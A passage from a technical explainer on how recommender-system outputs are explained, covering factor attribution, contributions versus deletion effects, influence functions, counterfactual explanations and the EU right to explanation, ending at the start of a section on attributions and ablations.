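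5. To find the influence of an attribute on one predicted rating, replace its value with one drawn at random from the other films, keep the remaining attributes fixed, and average the change in the rating.

The output might be that a user got *Star Trek* because it is science fiction and has keywords about action in space.

Datta and colleagues measured how far the shadow model was from the original, both in its factor values and in its ratings. Decision trees did better than linear predictors on both measures, and the closest match came from a model with 50 factors and trees up to five levels deep. (They plot the errors and do not state the values.)

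The researchers also tested whether the method finds the real reasons for a rating, using simulated users whose preferences they had set themselves. A score of 1 means the measured influences match those preferences perfectly. In the easiest setting, with three user types and three factors, the method scored 0.75 against the true preferences and 0.51 against partly scrambled ones. In the hardest, with ten types and 15 factors, the scores were 0.22 and 0.19, so they barely distinguished true preferences from partly scrambled ones. The recommender was responsible for some of the error. When the researchers instead built a factor model by hand that encoded the preferences directly, the method recovered them perfectly. They did not test the explanations on real users.

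This method avoids the rotation problem when the predictors are linear, because rotating the factors rotates the estimates in the same way and leaves the shadow model's ratings unchanged. Decision trees make the method more accurate, but their explanations may depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. A tree splits the films into groups to suit one factor at a time, so different axes can lead to different splits.

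The shadow model also differs from the recommender in its inputs, since the recommender has never received a genre or a keyword. If someone relabelled *Star Trek* as a romance, the shadow model's rating could change, but the recommender's would not. The explanation shows only that films with these attributes tend to have factor values that score highly with this user's vector. That may be useful, but it is not a faithful explanation unless the two models match very closely.

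Loepp, Donkers and colleagues narrow this gap in TagMF by building the tags users give to items into the factor model. The recommender then uses the tags to make its recommendations, instead of having them added afterwards to interpret the factors.

### When similar vectors do not mean similar items

Engineers often explain a recommendation by comparing whole vectors rather than individual factors, as in "we showed you A because it is similar to B". A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the angles between them, so this looks safer than naming a factor.

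*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that relying on cosine similarity is not safe for some models, because stretching the factors can change it. In the original vectors, A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.43. After the tenfold stretch above, A is (0.3, 1), C is (0.05, 4), and their similarity is 0.96. A harmful dieting video and a harmless video about something else now appear nearly identical, although every score and every factor's contribution is unchanged.

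Whether this can happen depends on the penalty used in training. The usual penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, so the stretch would raise it by increasing the user's squared length from 5 to 401. With this penalty, Steck and colleagues find that the cosine similarities are unique. An alternative penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, which stretching does not change, so the similarities are arbitrary. In the extreme case, where the model has as many factors as items, one allowed stretch makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. The alternative penalty has produced more accurate predictions than the usual one in experiments.

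They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, then trained models with 50 factors. Rescaling the same trained model in three reasonable ways gave very different results for which items belonged together. Even for the usual penalty, which gives unique similarities, they leave open whether those similarities are the best ones. Stark had already observed that two penalties can each give a unique but different answer.

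Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from measuring angles in a model that wasn't trained to get them right. Keeping every item's vector at length 1 during training removes the ambiguity, because stretching the vectors generally changes their lengths. Rescaling them to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the angles. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for recommenders trained on ordinary dot products. Fixing the length during training also doesn't help with factor attribution, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

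*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to neural networks and recommends relying on quantities that stay the same under any change of coordinates that preserves the information in the model. In a factor model, these include the scores, the order of the list, and the change in a score when we delete one of the user's past actions.

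## Attributing a recommendation to the user's past actions

"Because you watched these two videos" is a clearer explanation for a user than "factor 1 contributed 6 points". Older recommenders called neighbourhood models could easily give such explanations, because they score an item by averaging the user's ratings of similar items, weighted by similarity. The explanation lists the items that counted most. But Hu and colleagues found a neighbourhood model less accurate than a factor model on television data. The shows people went on to watch were on average 10.7% of the way down the neighbourhood model's lists, compared with 8.4% for a model with 200 factors.

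A factor model compresses all of a user's past actions into one vector. Hu and colleagues recover the separate actions by substituting the formula for that vector into the score.

### Rewriting the score as a sum over past actions

Their training procedure, alternating least squares, fixes the items' vectors and solves for the users' vectors, then fixes the users' vectors and solves for the items', and repeats. While the items' vectors are fixed, each user's vector has an exact solution. For one user, write $a_j$ for the recorded preference for item $j$ (1 or 0) and $c_j$ for its confidence. The user's vector $p$ minimises

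$$\sum_{j} c_j\,(a_j - p\cdot q_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert p\rVert^2$$

The sum covers every item, watched or not. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\Big(\sum_j c_j\, q_j q_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)\,p = \sum_{j\ \text{watched}} c_j\, q_j$$

Unwatched items drop out of the right-hand side because their preference is 0. If $W$ is the inverse of the matrix on the left, then $p$ is $W$ times the sum on the right, and the score of item $i$ is

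$$\text{score}_i = q_i\cdot p = \sum_{j\ \text{watched}} s_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad s_{ij} = q_i^\top W q_j$$

Each past action now contributes its own term, which is the similarity between the past item and the recommended one multiplied by the system's confidence that the user liked the past item. Rotating the factors doesn't change any term, because the rotation cancels within $s_{ij}$.

The similarity $s_{ij}$ differs between users because $W$ depends on everything the user has and hasn't watched. Hu and colleagues consider this realistic, since people disagree about which shows are alike.

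The equation is exact only if $p$ is the least-squares solution for the current item vectors, which stochastic gradient descent doesn't guarantee. *Explaining Recommendations of Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Pilászy and Tikk, 2009) proposes a similar method for models trained by gradient descent.

Hu and colleagues tried their method on four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. They report the five largest contributors to three recommendations for one viewer:

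| Recommended show | Past shows that contributed most | Their share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| *So You Think You Can Dance* | *Hell's Kitchen*, *Access Hollywood*, *Judge Judy*, *Moment of Truth*, *Don't Forget the Lyrics* | 36% |
| *Spider-Man* | *Batman: The Series*, *Superman: The Series*, *Pinky and The Brain*, *Power Rangers*, *The Legend of Tarzan* | 40% |
| *Life in the E.R.* | *Adoption Stories*, *Deliver Me*, *Baby Diaries*, *I Lost It!*, *Bringing Home Baby* | 35% |

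The lists look sensible, but three recommendations to one viewer are little evidence of how useful such lists are in general. The shares are more informative, since 60% to 65% of each score came from shows that aren't on the list. A message that names five shows as "the reason" therefore leaves out most of the score.

The shares also depend on how the company turns viewing into confidence. When a viewer left the television on one channel, Hu and colleagues halved the recorded viewing of the third consecutive show and cut that of the fifth by 99%. Without this adjustment, shows that played while nobody was watching would probably have had larger contributions.

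### A contribution is not a removal effect

If one video in a user's history accounts for half of a score, deleting that video usually won't halve the score, though a user who learns of the attribution may expect it to.

In a simple example, a model has one factor, a penalty of λ = 1, and three dieting videos that each have an entry of 1. The user has watched a tenth of two of them, which gives each a confidence of 5 under the rule 1 + 40r. The unwatched third video has a confidence of 1. The matrix is a single number, 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12, so every similarity is 1/12. The third video's score is 10/12, and each watched video contributes 5/12, half of the score.

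If the user deletes one of the watched videos, the system treats it as unwatched, with a preference of 0 and a confidence of 1. The 12 becomes 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the score becomes 5/8. The score therefore falls by only a quarter, from 0.83 to 0.63. The other video's contribution rises from 5/12 to 5/8 because its similarity to the third video rises from 1/12 to 1/8.

We can derive the general formula from the equations above, keeping the items' vectors fixed. Deleting action $k$ replaces the term $c_k q_k q_k^\top$ in the matrix with $q_k q_k^\top$. The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

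$$W' = W + \frac{(c_k-1)\,W q_k q_k^\top W}{1-(c_k-1)\,s_{kk}}$$

The sum over watched items also loses its term $c_k q_k$. Multiplying the reduced sum by $W'$ and then by $q_i$ gives the new score:

$$\text{score}'_i = \text{score}_i - c_k s_{ik} + \frac{(c_k-1)\,s_{ik}\,(\text{score}_k - c_k s_{kk})}{1-(c_k-1)\,s_{kk}}$$

Collecting the terms gives the removal effect:

$$\text{score}_i - \text{score}'_i = s_{ik}\,\frac{c_k-(c_k-1)\,\text{score}_k}{1-(c_k-1)\,s_{kk}}$$

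Here $\text{score}_k$ is the model's score for item $k$ before the deletion. In the example, the formula gives 1/12 × (5 − 4 × 10/12) / (1 − 4/12) = 5/24, which is the fall from 20/24 to 15/24.

The contribution, by comparison, is $s_{ik}c_k$. A positive contribution overstates the removal effect if $\text{score}_k$ is greater than $c_k s_{kk}$, the part of item $k$'s score that comes from the user having watched $k$ itself. This happens when the user's other viewing also raises $k$'s score, as it would if they had watched many similar videos. If the user in the example had watched a tenth of each of 20 dieting videos instead of two, each would contribute 5% of the score, but deleting one would lower the score by only about 1%.

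A contribution can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the user has watched one video twice (a confidence of 81) and a tenth of another (a confidence of 5), and the videos have entries of 1 and 2, respectively. A third video, unwatched and with an entry of 1, scores 0.88. The second video contributes 0.10 of that score, but deleting it raises the score to 0.93. This happens because the second video's own score is 1.77, well above its recorded preference of 1, so fitting that preference was keeping the user's entry down.

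Removal effects also don't have to add up to the score, unlike contributions. In the original example, deleting either video alone lowers the score by 5/24, but deleting both lowers it by 20/24, to zero.

Finally, the sum has no term for videos the user didn't watch, although these can greatly affect the score. If we add 100 more unwatched dieting videos to the original example, the score drops from 10/12 to 10/112, while the two watched videos still contribute half each. The user therefore can't learn from a list of contributions that ignoring dieting videos would lower those videos' scores.

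### Changing a rating and deleting it

For recommenders that use ratings, Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2017), in *Exploring explanations for matrix factorization recommender systems (Position Paper)*, propose measuring both the contribution of each past rating to a prediction and the influence of changing that rating. They assume that there are many more users than items, so one user's ratings should hardly affect the items' vectors. The prediction is then approximately a linear function of those ratings.

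The code in *MF_explan.py* computes a past rating's influence as the derivative of the predicted rating with respect to that past rating, with the items' vectors fixed. It multiplies this influence by the past rating to get the rating's contribution.

Neither measure is the effect of deleting the rating. Suppose a user has rated two films, giving one 5 stars and the other 2. Both films have an entry of 1 in a model with one factor and no penalty, so the user's entry is the average, 3.5, and the model predicts 3.5 stars for a third film with the same entry. For the 2-star rating, the three numbers are:

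- Its influence is 0.5, because raising it by one star would raise the prediction by half a star.
- Its contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1 star.
- Its removal effect is −1.5 stars, because without it the model would predict 5.

An explanation based on contributions would therefore present a low rating for a similar film as a reason to recommend the third film. Influence is the right measure for a user thinking of changing a rating, and the removal effect is the right one for a user thinking of deleting it. Contributions divide the score correctly, but they don't predict the result of either action.

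### Estimating the effect of a deletion without retraining

The formula for the removal effect relies on least squares and on fixed item vectors. For other models, the direct method is to delete a record, train again and compare the predictions, but doing this for every past action would be very expensive. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result from the trained model alone:

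1. Give one training record $z$ slightly more weight in the objective. To a first approximation, the model's parameters $\theta$ move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ as the weight grows. Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that record, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all $n$ records.
2. Treat deletion as a change in weight of $-1/n$, since each record has a weight of $1/n$ in the average.
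3. Multiply the resulting change in the parameters by the gradient of the prediction $\hat y$.

The estimated influence of the record, meaning the prediction with it minus the prediction without it, is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \hat y^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This is an estimate of the removal effect, although Rastegarpanah and colleagues use "influence" for the effect of changing a rating.

The estimate is approximate because step 2 applies the rate from step 1 to a whole record, and that rate holds only for a tiny change in weight. In the example with two watched videos, this approximation leaves out the denominator of the removal formula and predicts a fall of 0.14 instead of 0.21. With 20 watched videos, the denominator is 0.96, so the error is small. The estimates should therefore be most accurate for users with long histories.

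Applying this to a recommender is slow, because $H$ has a row and a column for every number in every user's and item's vector. Even with a method that avoids computing $H$ explicitly, analysing one prediction on a dataset of a million film ratings could take up to an hour. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Interpretability into Latent Factor Models via Fast Influence Analysis*, point out that a prediction depends directly on only the user's vector and the item's vector. Their method, Fast Influence Analysis, lets only these two vectors change and considers only the ratings by that user or of that item. It was between 135 and 2,411 times faster for matrix factorisation, and always averaged less than two seconds per prediction.

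To test the estimates, Cheng and colleagues chose 100 predictions from each of two datasets, one of film ratings (MovieLens) and one of business reviews (Yelp). For each prediction, they deleted the rating with the largest estimated influence, retrained the model several times and averaged the change. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on MovieLens for matrix factorisation. For a neural recommender, it was 0.92 and 0.84. (The 2018 preprint, *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, gave 0.93 and 0.92 for the neural model.)

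This is good evidence that the method gets the largest effects in a factor model roughly right. But Cheng and colleagues tested only the top rating for each prediction, because randomness in retraining can hide smaller effects. So we don't know whether the method correctly ranks the second to sixth ratings, which its explanations also list. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, since it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true value.

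One of their own examples illustrates how easily people can misread such a list. The model predicted that a user with 53 past ratings would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars, and the six most influential ratings were:

| Past film | User's rating | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| *A Close Shave* | 3 | −0.036 |
| *The Best of Aardman Animation* | 3 | −0.034 |
| *The Princess Bride* | 3 | −0.030 |
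| *The Last Days of Disco* | 5 | +0.028 |
| *My Fair Lady* | 3 | −0.027 |
| *Dumbo* | 5 | +0.022 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest telling the user that the model predicted 4.04 "mostly because of" these six ratings, but their numbers don't support this. The influences sum to −0.077, so if the influences are additive, the model would have predicted slightly more than 4.04 without the six ratings. Each rating changes the prediction by less than 1%. The signs make sense, since the ratings of 3 lower the prediction and the ratings of 5 raise it.

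### How well the estimates hold up in neural models

*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) used Fast Influence Analysis to estimate what would happen if a user deleted a few past actions at once. The estimates were sums of each action's separate influence, and they were checked by retraining two neural recommenders on a set of film ratings. For one model, the typical error was 1.17, while the standard deviation of the true effects was about 3.7. For the other, the same type of neural model that Cheng and colleagues had tested, the error was 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.34. Because that error is larger than the standard deviation, guessing the average effect every time would have been slightly more accurate.

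The estimates for that second model still had a correlation of 0.77 with the true changes in score, so they were somewhat useful for ranking actions even though their sizes were badly off. Tran and colleagues attribute the errors to the assumption that deleting an action changes only the vectors of the user and the item, since a neural recommender also has network weights that all users share. They add that summing influences becomes less accurate as more actions are deleted.

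Retraining is also an imperfect standard of comparison. *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems* (2026) measures the effect of deleting whole blocks of users' interactions from a neural recommender. It compares retraining from scratch with a "warm start", which continues from the trained model. The two procedures gave effects of different sizes and, on some measures of list quality, opposite signs. On another measure, the sign was the same for all six blocks tested. So the effect of deleting interactions from a neural recommender can be ambiguous unless we specify how to retrain it.

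### What it means to delete an action

The effect of deleting a record depends on what replaces it. The removal formula treats the video as unwatched, which the model takes as weak evidence of dislike. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Netflix and Forget*, instead set the confidence of a deleted record to 0, so that it counts as neither liking nor disliking. In the example with two watched videos, the score then falls by a seventh, to 5/7, rather than by a quarter, to 5/8. A company that lets users remove items from their history has to choose between these treatments, and users are unlikely to know which it chose.

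Xu and colleagues consider someone who started a Korean drama with a partner, broke up mid-season and keeps getting recommendations for similar shows. To remove the drama's effect, they set the confidence for the deleted interactions to 0 and continue alternating least squares from the trained model, updating all user and item vectors. They prove that this minimises the same objective as retraining on the remaining data. They also warn that the solution isn't unique, so the result may differ from the model a particular retraining run would have produced.

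Research on removing data from trained recommenders, known as recommendation unlearning, also uses influence functions. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) warns that deleting one record can have a cascading effect on neighbouring data and make the model less useful. Fast Influence Analysis leaves out most of these indirect effects to save time. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) accounts for some of them by identifying users and items close to the deleted record and updating the model for those, with more weight on the ones the deletion affects most.

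The retraining problem doesn't arise in recommenders with an editable list of past items, such as those Barkan and colleagues study. They attribute scores in these models with path integration, which starts from a different user profile, moves gradually to the real one and adds up how the score responds to each item on the way. Because the contributions depend on the starting profile, Barkan and colleagues try several drawn from real data. An engineer who only needs the exact effect of removing one item can skip the attribution and run the model on the edited list.

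## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the recommendation

An engineer can run the model on many edited lists to look for the smallest edit that would have put a different item first. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling a loan applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000, and would have accepted her at £45,000. She can understand this, and perhaps act on it, without knowing how the lender's model works.

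For a recommender, a counterfactual explanation usually changes the user's past actions or the item's features. In the three-item example, item A leads B by 7 points to 6.5. If A's first entry were just below 2.75 instead of 3, B would come first. That is the smallest change to the entry that displaces A, but it replaces one dieting video with another. Lowering the entry further would never put C first, because B would still have 6.5 points to C's 5. Explaining what would have led to C requires looking specifically for a change that puts C first.

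### How to measure a small change

Wachter and colleagues search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f_w(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the real one, $x$. The method raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Unlike training, which adjusts $w$ to fit the data, this search keeps $w$ fixed and changes only the input.

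The answer depends heavily on $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted slightly better than average grades. They then looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. When $d$ was the sum of squared differences, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they adjusted for how much each feature varies between students, it was a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. Both answers are faithful to the same network. (For another student, the unadjusted measure gave a grade average of −1.6, which nobody can have.)

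As a default, they suggest measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical variation, because minimizing this sum tends to alter only a few features. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person can't change.

### The largest contribution and the cheapest change

Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, look for the smallest worsening of an item's features that would remove it from the user's list. They illustrate their method, CountER, with a choice between three phones. The model multiplies how much the user cares about each aspect by how well the phone does on it, then adds up the products. Phone A comes first with 42 points:

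| Aspect | User's interest | Phone A's rating | Contribution | Fall in rating that costs A 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 4 | 4.5 | 18 | 1.125 (25%) |
| Battery | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.9 (30%) |
| Price | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 (50%) |

CountER explains the recommendation by phone A's battery, because lowering A's battery rating from 3 to 2.1 is enough to move it out of first place. That change takes 4.5 points off A's score, and the last column shows how far each rating would have to fall to lower the score by the same amount. An explanation based on contributions would give the screen as the reason, even though A has the worst screen of the three phones and so can't have beaten the others because of it.

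The example shows that the largest contributor need not be the aspect that needs the smallest change to alter the recommendation. It doesn't show that the battery is the real reason for the recommendation. The battery needs the smallest change because the user cares about it most, so each point off its rating lowers the phone's score by 5 points. The other phones' ratings affect the size of this change only by determining A's lead. In a linear model like this one, the smallest single change would therefore be to the battery for any phone that the system recommended to this user, unless the phone's battery rating was too low to fall far enough. If we measure the changes in per cent instead, the screen needs the smallest change. To explain why A beat a particular rival, we would have to compare the two phones' ratings aspect by aspect.

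For real products, Tan and colleagues take the aspects from online reviews. A user's interest in an aspect depends on how often they mention it, and a product's rating depends on how often reviewers mention it and how favourably. A neural network turns these numbers into a score. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes to the product's ratings, CountER tries to solve

$$\min_\Delta\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert_0 \quad\text{such that the new score} \le \text{the score of the first item below the list}$$

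The first term penalises large changes, and the second counts the aspects that change. The exact problem is hard to solve, so CountER solves an approximate version and then checks that the item drops out.

This worked for 86% to 100% of recommendations in lists of five items, on one dataset from Yelp and four from Amazon. The explanations contained 2.79 aspects on average. When Tan and colleagues allowed only one aspect, the success rate was between 63% and 95%, so CountER could not reverse many recommendations by worsening just one aspect.

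### Finding the fewest past actions

Users may be able to edit their own history, though they can't change a phone's battery. In *PRINCE*, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2020) look for the smallest set of a user's past actions whose deletion would have put a different item first. Trying every set is impractical because 50 actions can form about a thousand trillion sets.

The recommender uses a graph that links users to the items they have rated or reviewed, and items to their reviews and categories. A random walk starts at the user and follows links, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the user. An item's score, called its personalised PageRank, is the share of the walk's steps that land on it.

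Deleting an action cuts one of the user's links, which can change every item's score. But Ghazimatin and Saha Roy prove that when we compare only two items, each action has a fixed value, which is how much more it favours the recommended item than the possible replacement. The recommended item stays ahead as long as the values of the remaining actions add up to more than zero. PRINCE therefore proceeds as follows:

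1. Choose a possible replacement item and compute the value of each action.
2. Delete the action with the largest value, then the next largest, until the sum falls below zero.
3. Do the same for every other possible replacement, and keep the smallest set.

In the paper's toy example, a user has two actions with values of 0.095 and −0.022. Deleting the first leaves a sum of −0.022, so the replacement scores higher than the original recommendation. The procedure always finds a smallest set if there is one, because deleting an action doesn't change the values of the others. In factor models, however, deleting one past action changes the contributions of the rest.

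Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested PRINCE on 500 users from Amazon and 500 from Goodreads, a book review site. With replacements drawn from the user's top five items, the sets contained an average of 3.41 actions for Amazon and 1.66 for Goodreads. Deleting actions in order of their contribution to the recommended item's score took 4.62 and 2.19 actions. Deleting an action that contributes a lot to the top item doesn't help if it contributes just as much to competing items.

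One Amazon user was recommended a baby stroller, but would have been recommended a Google Chromecast if they hadn't given a high rating to a storage unit from the baby section. Deleting the user's actions in order of their contribution to the recommendation displaced the stroller only after five deletions, starting with a high rating for men's hair paste.

The size of the set also depends on which replacements the researchers allow. On Amazon, the set averaged 5.09 actions when replacements came from the top three items, but 1.80 when they came from the top 20. An explanation may therefore be short just because the method had many replacements to choose from.

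Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk found the explanations only moderately useful, rating them 1.91 on average on a scale where 2 means "partially useful". Explanations that traced a path from the user to the item, often through other users, averaged 1.78.

Tran and colleagues adapted PRINCE to neural recommenders in a method called ACCENT, which uses Fast Influence Analysis to estimate the effect of each deletion. Like PRINCE, ACCENT ranks actions by their effect on the gap between two items' scores. Suppose that deleting one past action would lower A's score from 7 to 4 and C's from 5 to 2.5, while deleting another would lower A's to 4.8 and leave C's at 5. The first deletion lowers A's score more, but only the second puts C first.

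To check the explanations, Tran and colleagues took 452 users of the film site MovieLens, deleted the actions that each explanation named, retrained the model and looked at whether the predicted replacement came first:

| Recommender | Method | Predicted replacement came first | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational Collaborative Filtering | ACCENT | 82% | 2.8 |
| Relational Collaborative Filtering | Ranking by effect on the top item's score | 81% | 4.9 |
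| Neural Collaborative Filtering | ACCENT | 57% | 4.7 |
| Neural Collaborative Filtering | Ranking by effect on the top item's score | 54% | 9.1 |

Looking at the gap makes explanations much shorter but hardly more reliable. With Neural Collaborative Filtering, 43% of ACCENT's explanations were wrong because the original item stayed on top or a different item from the one predicted replaced it. ACCENT sometimes overestimates the combined effect of several actions and stops adding them too early. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the model to check each explanation, and adding more actions if the explanation fails. This would help, but retraining a model for every explanation takes far too much computation for a large service.

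### Deleting the named reasons, and keeping only them

To see whether the aspects in an explanation really account for a recommendation, Tan and colleagues use two tests like those that Barkan and colleagues apply to past actions. The deletion test sets those aspects to zero for every item in the stock, and the explanation passes if the recommended item drops out of the list. The keeping test sets all the other aspects to zero, and the explanation passes if the item stays in. They compared CountER with several older methods, including the Explicit Factor Model, which names the aspects where the user's interest and the item's quality match best. The table gives the share of explanations that passed on three of the five datasets:

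| Dataset | Explicit Factor Model, deletion | Explicit Factor Model, keeping | CountER, deletion | CountER, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 17% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Amazon electronics | 30% | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Amazon Kindle books | 52% | 96% | 64% | 79% |

The older method explains a recommendation by the aspects on which the item is a good match. These aspects are usually enough to keep the item in the list, but the item often stays in without them because it also does well on other aspects.

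CountER's lead on the deletion test is less impressive than it looks, because the method searches for aspects whose worsening removes the item from the recommendations, and the test then removes those same aspects. However, CountER worsens the aspects slightly for one item, while the test zeroes them for all items. On Kindle books, more than a third of CountER's explanations failed the test.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether the explanations named the aspects that users later praised in their reviews. On this measure, which combines precision and recall, CountER scored 22% for electronics and the Explicit Factor Model scored 27%. CountER did better when it was limited to aspects the user had mentioned before, but its score on the deletion test then fell from 97% to 78% for electronics. An explanation that is closer to the user's reasons can therefore be a less accurate account of how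 the model produced the recommendation.

None of these tests measures whether the replacement is any better than the original recommendation. An explanation for A would pass the deletion test if B replaced A, even if B were no better.

### Which items a user could ever reach

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would lead the system to recommend it. The user's recourse is the share of unseen items that they can reach. An item is available if at least one possible user can reach it.

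In a factor model that shows one item at a time, an item's availability depends on where it lies relative to the other items. The model represents each item as a point and picks the one furthest in the direction of the user's vector. If a rubber band were stretched around all the points, only the items at its corners could come first.

In the three-item example, B is barely a corner. Its vector is about 0.80 times A's plus 0.17 times C's, so its score is about 0.80 times A's score plus 0.17 times C's. B can therefore come first only for a user whose scores for A and C are both negative. To put B first for the user in the example, a change to their history would have to make both scores negative.

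The replacement for A therefore depends on what we change. If we change the user's history until A loses first place, the replacement is C (as long as A or C still has a positive score). If the company removes A from the stock, the replacement is B. The user would also get B after watching A, if the system doesn't recommend the same item twice. A counterfactual about the user's history can make the system look safer than it is, because it doesn't show that B, which is also harmful, ranks second.

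For longer lists, checking availability exactly takes too long. Dean and colleagues instead test whether the system would recommend an item to a user whose vector equals the item's. An item that passes is certainly available, but some other user might still be able to reach an item that fails. B fails this test when the system shows only one item, because a user with B's vector, (2.5, 1.5), gives B a score of 8.5 and A a score of 9.

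Dean and colleagues ran this check on models trained on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 factors, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 factors, about 99% did. The check gives only a lower bound on availability, so the true figure for the smaller model could be higher than the "only about 60% availability" they describe. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends them, they will get few new ratings, which could keep them out of reach after retraining.

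Adding factors makes more films available, but users then have to change more ratings to reach them. If every film is available, a user can reach any of them by controlling as many ratings as the model has factors (512 ratings for a 512-factor model), provided that the vectors of the rated films are linearly independent. Dean and colleagues estimated recourse for 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their past ratings, large models gave more recourse to users with long histories, and small models gave more to users with short ones. When users could only rate five new films, small models gave more recourse, and rating five random films gave slightly more than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings.

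These results assume that the items' vectors stay fixed and that users can give any rating between 0 and 5, including fractions. They also describe what users could do, which may be very different from what they would do. Dean and colleagues measure how difficult an item is to reach by how far the user's ratings would have to depart from their existing or predicted ones. The user in the example may be able to reach C only by giving ratings that are very far from these.

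### Several correct answers

Many sets of actions can tie for smallest. Suppose the user has finished four similar dieting videos, and deleting any one of them would cut A's lead over C by 1.1 points. A leads by 2 points, so deleting any of the six possible pairs would put C ahead. Ghazimatin and Saha Roy acknowledge that the smallest set may not be unique, but they don't consider this a problem. It isn't one for a user who only wants C, since any pair would work. But a user who wants to know what the system responds to could easily conclude from an explanation naming two videos that the other two made no difference.

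Wachter and colleagues found a more serious example in their network for law students. The closest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race, but those for white students left race unchanged. A white student who saw only their own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn that an attribute may be relevant even if a counterfactual doesn't change it.

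The advice also concerns the user's past actions. A user who is told "If you hadn't watched these two videos, you would have seen C" can delete those two records, if the service allows it. Simply not watching such videos from now on may not lead to C, because the old records may still count. The advice may also stop being true. Every counterfactual in this literature holds something about the system fixed, such as the trained weights, the graph's rules or the training procedure, and a company can change any of these before the user acts. Because these are held fixed, the explanation also leaves out how changing the system itself would have affected the recommendation.

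### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gave people no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They wanted companies to provide counterfactual explanations anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have such a right when an automated decision significantly affects them.

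The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw this contradiction as a sign that the company's information was false. A court-appointed expert said that the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

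The Court of Justice ruled that the explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and has to cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation's main purpose is to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it.

A counterfactual explanation states how different data would have changed the result. It is short, and a customer can understand it without any mathematics. A regulator can check it by running the assessment again with the altered data, which would be a good way to catch a company whose explanation doesn't match its decision.

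A single counterfactual is a less convincing account of the principles behind the decision, because the company can choose which one to give. The data included the customer's date of birth, address and sex. If changing any one of these would have reversed the decision, the company could mention her address and leave out her sex, and she might never learn that she had grounds to contest it. Several counterfactuals covering all the data would be much better.

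The ruling may not help the user who saw A. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, such as refusing credit. A recommender usually chooses videos automatically, but the user would have to argue that showing one video to someone with an eating disorder is comparable to refusing them a contract.

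## Does an attribution predict what happens when a component is changed?

In a factor model, setting a latent factor to zero lowers the score by exactly that factor's contribution. In a neural network, the attribution and the effect of the change can differ, because later parts of the network use the outputs of earlier parts and may respond when those outputs change. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether an attribution predicts the effect of a change. Most of these experiments use image classifiers and language models rather than recommenders, but they are relevant to recommenders built from the same parts, such as X's newer system, which is a transformer.

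### Attributions fitted to predict ablations

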